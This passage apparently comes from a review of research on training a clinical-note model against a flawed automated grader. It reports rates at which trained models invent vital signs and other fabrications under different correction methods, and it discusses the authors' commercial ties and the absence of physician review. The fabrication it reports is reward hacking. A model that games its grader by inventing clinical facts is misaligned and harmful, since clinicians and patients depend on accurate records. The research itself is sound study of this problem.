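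The envelope's special weighting may not have been necessary. When the researchers labelled notes straight from the model trained on the uncorrected grader, only 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for ordinary notes. Quality was about the same as with the envelope. The weighting did help in small simulations where the grader overrated some bad outputs much more than others, because the trained model then mainly produced the most overrated one, which hid the others. For clinical notes, I would try the simpler method first.

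Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with Abridge, a company that makes software for writing clinical notes, and two of them did the work as interns there. They have a commercial interest in the problem, but they published their code and reported the comparison that favoured the simpler method. No physician reviewed the notes, which is a bigger limitation. The "expert" was a model from the same family as the one that rewrote the rubric, so both may miss the same problems. Physicians could have labelled the eight notes in each run, even if they could not have scored every note in the evaluation.

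An earlier run with older models and a different "expert", Claude Opus 4.8, gave a similar result. Three or more invented vital signs appeared in 17.4% of notes after correction with ordinary notes and in 0.2% after correction with envelope notes. But 65.3% of the notes from the better of these two models still contained substantive fabrication, compared with 71.9% before training.
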